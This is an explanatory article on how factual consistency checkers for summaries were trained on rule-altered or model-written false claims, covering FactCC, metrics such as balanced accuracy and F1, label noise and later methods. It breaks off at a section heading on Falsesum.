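# Training factual consistency checkers on synthetic data when no labelled examples exist

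## Checking a text against its source, and the missing training data

A factual consistency checker is a model that takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the document supports the claim. The claim is usually a sentence from a summary, or from an answer that a language model gave after reading the document. Developers use checkers to measure how often a system makes things up, to pick the best of several drafts, and to flag suspect sentences for human reviewers. A checker learns from labelled examples, but in 2019, when researchers wanted to train one for machine-written summaries, no dataset of such examples existed. One group wrote a program to make them. It took sentences from ordinary news articles, changed some so that the article no longer supported them, and labelled each one according to the change. Researchers have since tried several other ways to make up for the missing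 data, but it is still unclear whether a checker trained on artificial errors can catch real ones.

### Consistency and truth

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines a summary as factually consistent if it contains only statements that the source document entails. This differs from factuality, which means truth about the world, because a claim can be false but entailed by a mistaken document, or true but not entailed by the document.

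*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article that shows how a claim can be true but unsupported by its source. Among other things, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith won 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary for London mayor, that his main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and that the current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year. A summary might claim that Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election. The election did take place in 2016, but the article never mentions that year, so a checker should label the claim inconsistent. Conversely, if the reporter had got the vote share wrong, a summary that repeated the wrong figure would be false but consistent.

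Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences from the document don't count. They classify hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material from the document or combines it wrongly. For example, one summarizer wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article describes Khan only as a likely candidate and identifies someone else as mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, as when another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel. The year 2016 is also extrinsic, although it is correct.

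*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) instead calls an error intrinsic if the document contradicts it, and extrinsic if the document neither supports nor contradicts it. Under this definition, the Khan error would be extrinsic rather than intrinsic, since nothing in the three facts above rules out that Khan was once mayor. Sorting errors by origin is more useful for making training data, because a program that only shuffles a document's own names and numbers will produce intrinsic errors and hardly any extrinsic ones.

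Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a checker should flag a true addition like "2016". They would accept such additions where they make a better summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that they could improve summaries. The strict rule of flagging every unsupported addition would rarely flag a true one, at least with the summarizers of that time, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were wrong.

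### What a checker learns from, and how to score it

A checker is a function f(D, c) that labels a claim c as consistent or inconsistent with a document D. Most checkers compute a probability first and then apply a cutoff.

Building a checker takes three sets of labelled examples. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the development set to choose between versions of the model and set the cutoff. They keep the test set aside until the end, to estimate how well the finished checker will do on new claims. The training set needs both consistent and inconsistent claims, because a model trained only on consistent ones could score perfectly in training by always answering "consistent". The inconsistent claims also have to closely resemble consistent ones. If they were all about some other subject, the model could learn only to compare topics.

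Weak supervision means training on labels that a rule, a program or a model assigned, which are cheap but sometimes wrong. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a general system for this. Users write small labelling functions, which are heuristics of unknown accuracy, and the software weighs their outputs against each other without using any correct labels. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster this way than with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models predicted better. The approach assumes that a great many noisy labels train a better model than a few clean ones. This applies only to training data. Wrong labels in a test set would make the measurement unreliable, so Kryściński and colleagues still labelled their development and test sets by hand.

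Accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are inconsistent. A checker that never flags anything is 95% accurate. A checker that flags 100 claims, 40 of them correctly, is only 93% accurate, even though it finds most of the inconsistent claims.

| | Never flags | Flags 100, of which 40 rightly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain accuracy | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on the 950 consistent claims | 100% | 93.7% |
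| Accuracy on the 50 inconsistent claims | 0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 86.8% |
| F1 for inconsistent claims | 0 | 0.53 |

The useless checker scores higher on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent examples and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a checker that always gives the same answer gets 50%, however rare the errors are. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right, here 40/100) with recall (the share of errors caught, here 40/50) as 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on how common errors are. On a test set with 500 claims of each kind, the same checker's balanced accuracy would still be 86.8%, but its F1 would rise to 0.86, so F1 scores from different test sets are not comparable.

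### Summarizers in 2019

A summarizer can be extractive, copying sentences from the document, or abstractive, writing new ones. Researchers developed abstractive summarizers mostly on news, often using two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with their bullet-point highlights. The version in *Get To The Point* (2017) has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens (roughly, words) and summaries averaging 56. For XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata collected 226,711 BBC articles and used the one-sentence introduction of each as its summary and the rest as the document (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). XSum summaries are highly abstractive, while CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the source. In XSum, 36% of the distinct words in a summary and 83% of the distinct two-word sequences are absent from the article, compared with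 17% and 54% in both CNN and DailyMail.

The difference matters because errors become more common as summaries reword their source more. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summary sentences contain more factual errors when they overlap less with their source. For *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers check 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of three systems. They found errors in 8% of the summaries from the system that reworded least, and in 25% and 26% of those from the other two.

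Most papers of the time repeat the figure "up to 30%" for inconsistent summaries, which rests on fairly little evidence. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, found fabricated facts in 27 of 100 outputs, but their system condensed single sentences into headlines rather than summarizing whole documents. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, read 200 pairs of articles and abstractive summaries and found consistency problems in 60, or 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is adequate as a rough rate for CNN/DailyMail systems, but the rate on XSum was far higher. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark each of 2,500 summaries, and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. By that measure, four summarization models hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries.

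In XSum, 77% of the journalists' own summaries contained information that the article didn't support. The summaries are the introductions to BBC articles, which often hold facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Treating human-written summaries as ready-made consistent examples would therefore mislabel about three in four on XSum. Huang and colleagues describe two XSum checkers from 2020 that nevertheless take the reference summaries as consistent by default.

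The standard score, ROUGE, did not reveal any of these errors. It measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, and does not use the source document. "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii", an example from Huang and colleagues, share all but one word. Cao and colleagues give a real case. The source sentence reports that officials had postponed the return of Bosnian refugees after the UN refugee agency left a joint scheme, but in the summary the refugees themselves are postponed and the agency has left Bosnia. The summary still had a respectable ROUGE-1 score of 0.57.

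ROUGE also correlates only weakly with human ratings of consistency. For *Neural Text Summarization*, five judges rated each summary that 13 systems had produced for 100 articles. The correlation between ROUGE and their consistency ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement, and adding more reference summaries weakened the correlation. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE, and 0.43 for a model trained for a different task, natural language inference.

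### Borrowed data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Consistency checking looks like the same task, with the document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and NLI had plenty of training data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presents the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Annotators read a sentence and wrote three more to pair with it: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

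The fit is worse than it looks. An MNLI premise averages 22 words, and a news article runs to several hundred. Falke and colleagues worked around the length by comparing sentences one at a time. With N(d, s) as the probability that document sentence d entails summary sentence s, they scored a summary S of n sentences as

score(S) = (1/n) × Σ max N(d, s),

where the sum runs over the summary's sentences and the maximum over the document's. Each summary sentence therefore needs only one document sentence to back it. That goes wrong when a claim draws on two sentences at once, or when the supporting sentence has a "she" whose name comes a paragraph earlier.

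They then gave five NLI models pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, along with the source sentence. The models preferred the incorrect sentence in 32% to 43% of pairs, compared with 16% for people. One source sentence was about a house that was built for a former Australian prime minister and had just opened for inspection. In the incorrect summary, the house had been built for inspection. All five models gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shared words and were also affected by the change of genre, since MNLI contains no daily news.

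The other candidate for training data was fact-checking data. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by paraphrase, negation or substitution. Other annotators labelled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Programs would soon make many of these changes automatically for summaries. But FEVER's claims average only 9.4 tokens, and a system has to find the evidence for them anywhere in Wikipedia, whereas a consistency checker is given one document and has to stick to it even where Wikipedia disagrees.

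Kryściński and colleagues trained one checker on MNLI and another on FEVER, then tested both on sentences from CNN/DailyMail summarizers. Balanced accuracy was 51.5% and 52.1% respectively, and F1 was below 0.09 for both, little better than the checker above that never flags anything. This result somewhat understates the value of the borrowed data, because they reduced the labels to two before training by removing every neutral example (in FEVER, "not enough information"). Neutral examples resemble extrinsic errors, and as Falke and colleagues point out, content that is merely neutral towards the document is still an error in a summary. Maynez and colleagues kept all three MNLI labels and got their 0.43 on XSum, where most errors are extrinsic. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the neutral class may not fully explain the different results. NLI data was of some use, but it was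 clearly no replacement for examples of the task itself.

Kryściński and colleagues judged that a large hand-labelled training set would cost too much, so they had a program alter sentences from the documents, with the type of alteration determining the label. Later groups had language models write the examples, since these can rephrase a whole sentence or passage rather than swap a single word by rule. Others collected real output from summarizers and chatbots and had a larger "teacher" model label it. Some groups still paid people to annotate examples.

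## Altering source sentences by rule

Before writing any rules, Kryściński and colleagues studied the errors that summarizers made. Most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while wrong negations and failures of common sense were less common. They also noticed that the summarizers of 2019 reworded very little, so a summary sentence was usually a light paraphrase of one sentence or phrase in the article. A sentence copied from the article can therefore stand in for a correct summary sentence, and the same sentence with one name swapped for another can stand in for an incorrect one. They trained their checker, FactCC, on these imitations, so its training set required no summaries or annotators, only articles of the kind the summarizers worked on.

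### The procedure

The program treats every article in the same way:

1. It splits the article into sentences, picks one at random and stores it as a consistent claim.
2. It paraphrases that sentence and stores the paraphrase as another consistent claim.
3. It applies each label-changing alteration to the original sentence and to the paraphrase, and stores every result as an inconsistent claim.

Each alteration starts from an unaltered claim, so an inconsistent claim contains only one deliberate error. The program stores the whole article with each claim because Kryściński and colleagues found that comparing single sentences, as Falke and colleagues did, was not enough. The program also records the original sentence's position in the article and which words of the claim it changed.

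Nobody has to read an example to label it. An article always supports a sentence copied from it, and the designers decide once for each rule whether it preserves that support. Apart from machine translation fees, a million examples therefore cost little more than a thousand. Most inconsistent claims also differ from a consistent claim about the same article by only a word or two.

### The rules

The program paraphrases sentences by back-translation. It uses Google's translation service to translate a sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English, which usually keeps the content but changes the wording slightly. Kryściński and colleagues chose these languages because translation systems handled them well. Without the paraphrases, every consistent claim would be an exact copy of an article sentence and almost no inconsistent claim would be, so a model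 could get a near-perfect training score just by checking whether the claim appears in the article.

For the entity and number swaps, the program runs spaCy, a tool that finds names, dates and amounts in a text, on both the claim and the article. It puts the names of people, places and institutions in one group, and dates and all other numbers in another. It then picks an item in the claim at random and replaces it with a different item from the article that belongs to the same group. In one of the published examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". In another, a $12.6 million lien becomes a $3.45 million one.

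Since the replacement comes from the same article, a checker has to work out which name belongs to which statement and can't catch the error just by looking for a name that the article lacks. The groups are broad, so a person can be replaced with a place, as in the Charlton example. But the code that Kryściński and colleagues released has separate rules for dates and other numbers, so a sum of money can't be replaced with a weekday.

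The pronoun swap replaces a gender-specific pronoun in the claim with another pronoun of the same grammatical type, such as a possessive with a possessive. For example, "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife". To negate a claim, the program picks a random auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "has", and adds "not" or "n't", or removes the negation if there already is one. For example, "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

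Noise injection does not change a claim's label. The program duplicates or deletes each word with a fixed probability, which can produce "Snow was was predicted". Summarizers at the time made similar errors, and a checker should not mistake clumsy text for unsupported text. The noise has to appear under both labels, because if only the inconsistent claims contained it, the model would learn to flag any claim with a repeated or missing word. In the preprint, Kryściński and colleagues applied this step to all training examples, and the published example of a number swap contains a stray "done done".

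### One article, ten claims

Here is an invented article of three sentences:

> Inspector Tom Reed found 14 cracks in Westbrook's Mill Street bridge last month. Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs. A new bridge would cost $20 million.

Suppose the program picks the second sentence and makes one paraphrase. With four label-changing rules, it could produce the following ten claims. For each one, it records the second sentence as the position in the article.

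| | Rule | Claim | Label | Changed words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Copy | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs. | Consistent | None |
| 2 | Back-translation | On Tuesday, Mayor Ana Alvarez said she would spend $3 million on repair work. | Consistent | None |
| 3 | Entity swap on 1 | Mayor Tom Reed said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs. | Inconsistent | Tom Reed |
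| 4 | Entity swap on 2 | On Tuesday, Mayor Westbrook said she would spend $3 million on repair work. | Inconsistent | Westbrook |
| 5 | Number swap on 1 | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $20 million on repairs. | Inconsistent | $20 million |
| 6 | Number swap on 2 | On Tuesday, Mayor Ana Alvarez said she would spend 14 on repair work. | Inconsistent | 14 |
| 7 | Pronoun swap on 1 | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that he would spend $3 million on repairs. | Inconsistent | he |
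| 8 | Pronoun swap on 2 | On Tuesday, Mayor Ana Alvarez said you would spend $3 million on repair work. | Inconsistent | you |
| 9 | Negation on 1 | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would not spend $3 million on repairs. | Inconsistent | would not |
| 10 | Negation on 2 | On Tuesday, Mayor Ana Alvarez said she wouldn't spend $3 million on repair work. | Inconsistent | wouldn't |

Adding noise could then turn claim 1 into "Mayor Ana Alvarez said on on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs", which is still consistent, or repeat the same word in claim 3, which would still be inconsistent.

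The examples vary a lot in difficulty. To reject claim 5, a checker has to recognize that the $20 million in the article is the price of a new bridge. Claim 6 looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article, so a model trained on it may learn to detect odd sentences rather than unsupported ones.

### How many of each label

Eight of the ten claims (80%) are inconsistent. Adding paraphrases would not change this share, because an article with p paraphrases and k label-changing rules yields 1 + p consistent claims and k(1 + p) inconsistent ones. The inconsistent share is therefore k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four rules and 83% for the five in the released code, where the date swap is a separate rule.

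Kryściński and colleagues report that 50.2% of the 1,003,355 examples in the actual training set are inconsistent. They do not explain in the paper or the code's documentation how they arrived at nearly equal halves. Some of the gap must come from rules that did not apply, since many sentences contain no gendered pronoun or no number. But this would explain the whole gap only if no more than about one rule in four applied to the average claim. A share this close to half suggests that they deliberately discarded surplus inconsistent examples, but that is a guess.

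The size of the dataset fits either explanation. If the program used each of CNN/DailyMail's 287,226 training articles once, it kept about 1.75 claims of each label per article, whereas the procedure as written yields two consistent claims and eight inconsistent ones. Following the published steps literally will therefore produce a different dataset, and probably a checker that flags too many claims as inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues also don't report how many inconsistent claims each rule produced, so the model may have seen mostly wrong names, mostly negations or an even mixture.

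### When a rule assigns the wrong label

Only the copied sentences have a guaranteed label. The other labels are right only if the rule had its intended effect.

Suppose the bridge article had a fourth sentence, "Alvarez faces an election in May." SpaCy would now find both "Ana Alvarez" and "Alvarez". The program checks that the two items in a swap differ, but if it compares only their spelling, it will treat these as different. The swap then produces "Mayor Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs", which is correct but has the label "inconsistent". The same can happen with "UN" and "United Nations". Swapping two different people can also leave a claim true. If an article reports that both Reed and Alvarez visited the bridge, changing "Reed visited the bridge" to "Alvarez visited the bridge" introduces no error.

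Back-translation can also cause the opposite problem, by adding an error to a claim that keeps the label "consistent". Kryściński and colleagues' own example has this problem. In the original sentence, a sheriff recalled some 200 badges after prosecutors released "the picture" in support of bribery "charges" against three officials. The back-translation changes "the picture" to "photos" and "charges" to "allegations". Unlike a charge, an allegation need not be a formal legal step, and one picture has become several. Few readers would object to either change in a summary, but under the strict definition of consistency, the original sentence supports only one picture. Noise can cause the same problem by deleting the word "not".

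A checker learns to flag correct statements if altered claims are wrongly labelled inconsistent, and to accept unsupported ones if paraphrases are wrongly labelled consistent. Some sampled sentences fit neither label. For example, the training data labels "Is it an aisle or a dance floor?" as consistent, although the question asserts nothing that an article could support.

Kryściński and colleagues did not estimate how many of their labels were wrong. The closest measurement comes from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, where Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara used similar rules to put errors into news articles (*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, 2026). To replace a name, they masked it and had a language model fill the gap. Sometimes the model chose an exact synonym, such as the other Japanese word for Europe. They therefore used a second language model to filter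 out synonyms among the replaced names and antonyms, which removed about 20% of the generated data. When they then checked the test articles by hand, 30 of the 1,100 altered ones (2.7%) still contained no factual error. They had already dropped a rule that replaced words with near-synonyms, because it too often left the text correct.

Neither figure applies directly to FactCC. A language model filling a gap tends to propose words that fit, including synonyms, whereas FactCC's rules use names from the article. A rate of 20% is therefore probably too high for FactCC. The 2.7% is what remained after a filter that FactCC doesn't have. If 2.7% of FactCC's inconsistent labels were wrong, that would be about 14,000 examples out of 504,000. Weak supervision usually works despite that much noise.

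A later pipeline, *CECOR* (2026), filters out failed alterations by keeping an altered claim only if it is confirmed to contradict the evidence. This would catch the swap between "Ana Alvarez" and "Alvarez". It would also discard altered claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts, which a checker's training data should include. In 2019 this filter would have been circular, because it requires a program that can reliably detect contradictions, which is most of what a consistency checker does.

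### Training and test data

FactCC starts from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of plain text. Kryściński and colleagues used the base version, which has 110 million parameters. The model receives the article and the claim together, and a single added layer uses its internal representation of the pair to label the claim "consistent" or "inconsistent". They trained it for ten passes over the million examples, with batches of 12 and a learning rate of 0.00002. This took about 23 hours on eight Nvidia V100 processors.

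BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, while CNN/DailyMail articles average 781. Kryściński and colleagues do not say how they handled longer articles. If they cut off the end, as was common, then some claims labelled consistent came from sentences the model never saw, which would be another source of label noise. A checker that cuts off articles also can't check a claim against "the entire body" of a long one, which was the aim.

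For development and testing, they collected summaries from the systems of ten earlier papers, split them into sentences and labelled these themselves, leaving out any too garbled to read. The development set has 931 sentences and the test set 503. They used the development set to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the method still needs some hand labels, though 931 is far fewer than a million. According to *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022), which reuses the test set, 441 of its sentences are consistent and 62 inconsistent.

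### Results on CNN/DailyMail

In January 2020, Kryściński and colleagues corrected some misaligned examples in the hand-labelled data and recomputed their results. This probably explains why the scores in the version they published later that year differ slightly from those in the October 2019 preprint. The figures below are balanced accuracy.

| Training data | Preprint | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
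| MNLI | 51.51 | 51.39 |
| FEVER | 52.07 | 52.07 |
| Altered sentences (FactCC) | 74.15 | 72.65 |
| Altered sentences with recorded positions (FactCCX) | 72.88 | 72.88 |

The F1 scores changed much more. FactCC's went from 0.51 to 0.86, and the score of the MNLI checker, which had been below 0.09, also became 0.86. The published column even puts the FEVER checker first, with 0.88. These numbers can't be F1 for inconsistent claims. They look like plain accuracy instead, and the size of the two classes makes it possible to test this. Let x be the number of inconsistent sentences that FactCC caught and y the number of consistent ones that it accepted. Then

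(x/62 + y/441)/2 ≈ 0.7265 and (x + y)/503 ≈ 0.86.

The only whole numbers that fit are x = 34 and y = 399:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 inconsistent sentences | 34 | 28 |
| 441 consistent sentences | 42 | 399 |

F1 for inconsistent sentences is then 0.49, close to the preprint's 0.51. The preprint's score fits 36 errors caught and 43 false alarms, so the drop from 74.15 to 72.65 amounts to two fewer errors caught and one fewer false alarm.

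FactCC therefore found 55% of the errors, and 45% of its flags were right. A checker that never flagged anything would have had a plain accuracy of 88%, higher than FactCC's. But by the same arithmetic, the MNLI checker caught only about 3 of the 62 errors, so training on altered sentences made a big difference. Because the test set has so few inconsistent sentences, the margin of error on FactCC's balanced accuracy is about six percentage points, still far smaller than its 21-point lead over MNLI.

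Individual test cases suggest what FactCC learned. It correctly flagged a claim that the Boston Marathon bomber Dzhokhar Tsarnaev was killed in the first blast. According to the article, one of his victims was, so the error is of the kind an entity swap produces. FactCC also wrongly flagged two correct claims. One was that a doctor's lawyer had called the charges against him baseless, where the article has "completely unsubstantiated". Back-translation rarely rewords a sentence so freely. The other was that *The Dukes of Hazzard* ran from 1979 to 1985, which combines dates from different sentences, and back-translation never merges sentences. FactCC missed the error in a claim that North Korea had accused Mexico of "using" one of its ships, when it had accused Mexico of illegally holding the ship, and none of the rules replaces a verb.

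### A ranking test and a second dataset

The lead over MNLI is smaller on the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, where a checker must give the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

| Checker | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- |
| BERT trained on NLI data by Falke and colleagues | 35.9% |
| BERT trained on FEVER by Kryściński and colleagues | 34.3% |
| ESIM, the best NLI model that Falke and colleagues tested | 32.4% |
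| BERT trained on MNLI by Kryściński and colleagues | 32.1% |
| FactCC | 30.0% |

FactCC beats the older BERT model by about six points and the MNLI checker from its own paper by only two. The test is somewhat unfair to FactCC, which was trained on whole articles but gets a single source sentence here, whereas MNLI consists of sentence pairs.

Still, the result suggests that the MNLI checker may not have done as badly on the 503 sentences as it seemed. By the arithmetic above, it flagged only about 12 of them. A checker can flag this few even if it gives incorrect claims lower probabilities than correct ones, as long as most of the probabilities fall on the "consistent" side of the cutoff. The MNLI checker does almost as well as FactCC at ranking pairs, which requires no cutoff. Part of FactCC's lead in balanced accuracy may therefore come from a better-placed cutoff and not from being better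 at checking claims against the articles. Kryściński and colleagues do not report a test with the cutoff adjusted for each checker, which would have settled this.

The order reverses on XSum. Kryściński and colleagues ran the same checkers on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The MNLI checker had a balanced accuracy of 59.92%, ahead of FEVER with 55.23%, FactCC with 54.11% and FactCCX with 53.05%. XSum's summaries are heavily reworded and often draw on distant parts of an article. Kryściński's team had expected the MNLI and FEVER checkers to do better on them, because people wrote the claims in those datasets in their own words, whereas the team's program paraphrases only one sentence at a time.

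The source of the errors probably matters too. FactCC's training set contains hardly any extrinsic errors, the most common kind on XSum. The MNLI checker trained without neutral examples but still did better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, so their absence can't be the only reason it scored poorly on CNN/DailyMail.

Kryściński and colleagues conclude that when summaries stay close to their source, labels generated by rule on text from the right domain are more useful than careful labels from a related task. The CNN/DailyMail results support this, subject to the reservation about the cutoff. BERT base is tiny by current standards, so the scores are best read as a 2019 comparison of training sets, not as a measure of how well checkers work now.

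### Marking the error

FactCCX (the X stands for explanations) is FactCC with extra output layers that pick out the passage in the article that bears on the claim and the words in the claim that are wrong. It does this by predicting the first and last word of each stretch of text. It learns these from the two positions that the program records for each example, at the same time as it learns the label. For claim 5 in the table above, it would learn to pick out the second sentence of the article and the words "$20 million".

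An advantage of altering text by rule is that the program can record exactly where it introduced an error, such as a replaced name. Annotators who label a claim as inconsistent must do extra work to mark the words responsible. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) also applies the same alterations to reference summaries and uses the positions of the changes as labels for parts of a sentence.

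One article in the test set reports that the guitarist B.B. King had left hospital. Angela Moore, a publicist for his daughter, said that he was back home resting. A summarizer turned this into a claim that Moore was back home resting. FactCCX correctly labelled the claim inconsistent and highlighted part of it and a passage in the article. The test set has no hand-marked positions to compare the model's highlights with, so Kryściński and colleagues asked human annotators to judge them, and most found them helpful.

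The extra task did not make the checker noticeably worse at its main one. FactCCX trailed FactCC by 1.3 points in the preprint and led by 0.2 after the correction, but both differences are too small to be meaningful on a test set with 62 errors.

### Later use of the rules

Name and number swaps remained useful after better checkers had appeared. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that AlignScore, a later checker, failed on claims with altered names or numbers. To address this, the paper added altered examples to AlignScore's training data. SpaCy again found the names and numbers, but a language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the replacements, so a person's name was replaced with a similar, realistic one rather than with another name from the article. For numbers, the model produced both consistent claims, by rewriting "100" as "one hundred",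 and inconsistent ones, by changing it to "101". FactCC's number rule only makes inconsistent claims, so its training set has no examples of a number that changes form but keeps its value, except any that back-translation happens to produce.

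## Having a language model write the false claims

A swap rule often makes claims that are odd as well as false, such as that the mayor of Westbrook "would spend 14 on repair work". A modern summarizer would rarely write such a sentence. Several groups have therefore had a language model write the false claims, because it produces fluent text and can change a verb, a cause or a whole clause. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) set the standard that a false claim should match a true one in style, length and vocabulary, and differ only in whether the document supports it.

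They also tested whether consistent and inconsistent claims look alike in older data by training a classifier to tell them apart without seeing the documents. If the claims looked alike, the classifier could only guess. On FactCC's training data, where guessing gives 51% accuracy, it was right 82% of the time. A checker trained on such data can therefore get most of the labels right without learning to use the documents.

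Fluent errors have less certain labels. A rule that replaces one number with another has a fairly predictable effect, but a model that rewrites a sentence may produce something true. To get labels without annotators, researchers have relied on the model's own ranking of its outputs, comparison with the original text, hiding the right answer from the model, and checks by other models.

### Low-ranked paraphrases

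Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, collected the lowest-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model. Such a model builds a sentence word by word, keeping a "beam" of the most probable candidates, and ends with a ranked list. Goyal and Durrett assumed that paraphrases near the top usually keep the meaning and that those at the bottom often change it. They generated ten paraphrases for each of 20,000 sentences and looked for errors in the bottom three. The model made these errors unprompted, such as giving a verb the wrong subject.

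A low-ranked paraphrase is seldom wrong throughout, so they labelled grammatical links instead of whole sentences. A dependency arc links a word to the word it depends on. In "The mayor repaired the bridge", one arc marks "mayor" as the subject of "repaired" and another marks "bridge" as its object. Each arc in a low-ranked paraphrase gets its label as follows:

- It is supported if it also occurs in the original sentence or in the reference paraphrase that came with the dataset.
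- It gets no label if it occurs in neither of these but does occur in the top-ranked paraphrase, which is probably right.
- Otherwise it is unsupported.

All arcs in the reference paraphrases count as supported. The training set has 100,000 sentence pairs and 520,000 labelled arcs. Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 pairs by hand and agreed with 82% of the automatic labels. The automatic method tended to label synonyms as unsupported and to label arcs as supported when they matched the original sentence but appeared in the wrong context.

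The trained checker gives each arc a probability of being supported and scores a sentence by averaging over its arcs. It uses the average because the minimum proved unstable, although the minimum better fits the definition that one unsupported arc makes a sentence inconsistent. A single unsupported arc therefore lowers the score less in a long sentence.

For comparison, Goyal and Durrett trained a checker on sentences in which they had swapped random words of the same part of speech. The table shows the percentage of arcs each checker labelled correctly.

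| Training data | Test on word swaps | Test on paraphrases | Test on synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word swaps | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 |

On the paraphrases, a checker that always answered "supported" would have scored 72.7, slightly more than the one trained on swaps. The synonym test contains only correct sentences, and the swap-trained checker rejected 70% of their links because every new link in its training data was an error. FactCC includes back-translated paraphrases to prevent this, so the result shows the risk of training on swaps without paraphrases and doesn't measure FactCC.

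The new checker put 16.4% of the human-labelled sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues in the wrong order, about as many as people did and far fewer than FactCC's 30.0%. Most of the improvement over FactCC came from a better starting model. Goyal and Durrett used ELECTRA, which got 18.0% wrong when they trained it on MNLI alone, whereas BERT trained on MNLI got 27.7% wrong. The new data therefore accounts for 1.6 points, or about six of the 373 pairs.

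The arc labels mattered more. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose to 26.1% when Goyal and Durrett labelled whole sentences instead, treating reference paraphrases as consistent and low-ranked ones as inconsistent. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* later tests the arc-level checker on errors from real summarizers.

### Damaging a sentence and refilling it

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, labelled individual words. Their method has three steps:

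1. Take a reference summary or translation, blank out a random share of its words (up to 40% for summaries) and replace some others at random.
2. Have BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, repair the sentence without seeing the source document.
3. Compare the result with the original sentence, and label every inserted or replaced word as hallucinated and the rest as supported.

Because BART isn't given the document, it fills the gaps with words that fit the sentence but may be unrelated to the document. Step 3 only compares spelling, so if BART replaces "automobile" with "car", the label is wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes but found the data good enough to train on.

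Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and its F1 for hallucinated words was between 0.55 and 0.66. F1 is easy to overrate when errors are common. If a share p of words is hallucinated, a detector that flags every word has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The last column below applies this formula to the shares they report. The synonym lookup is a simple baseline from their paper that flags a word if neither it nor a synonym occurs in the article.

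| Summarizer | Hallucinated words | Detector | Synonym lookup | Flagging every word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PtGen | 46.1% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| TConvS2S | 52.9% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| TranS2S | 46.7% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BERTS2S | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

By this measure, the detector did no better than flagging everything. It did learn something, since the reported figures imply that about 57% of the words it flagged for PtGen were hallucinated, compared with 46% of all words. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it performed poorly because it could read only 512 tokens and so missed the end of many articles.

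The translation results support this explanation, since a translation's source is usually a single sentence. In the output of two translation systems, human annotators marked 18% and 11% of the words as hallucinated. Flagging every word would give F1 scores of 0.31 and 0.20, but the detector reached 0.66 and 0.42.

### Falsesum: rewriting human summaries

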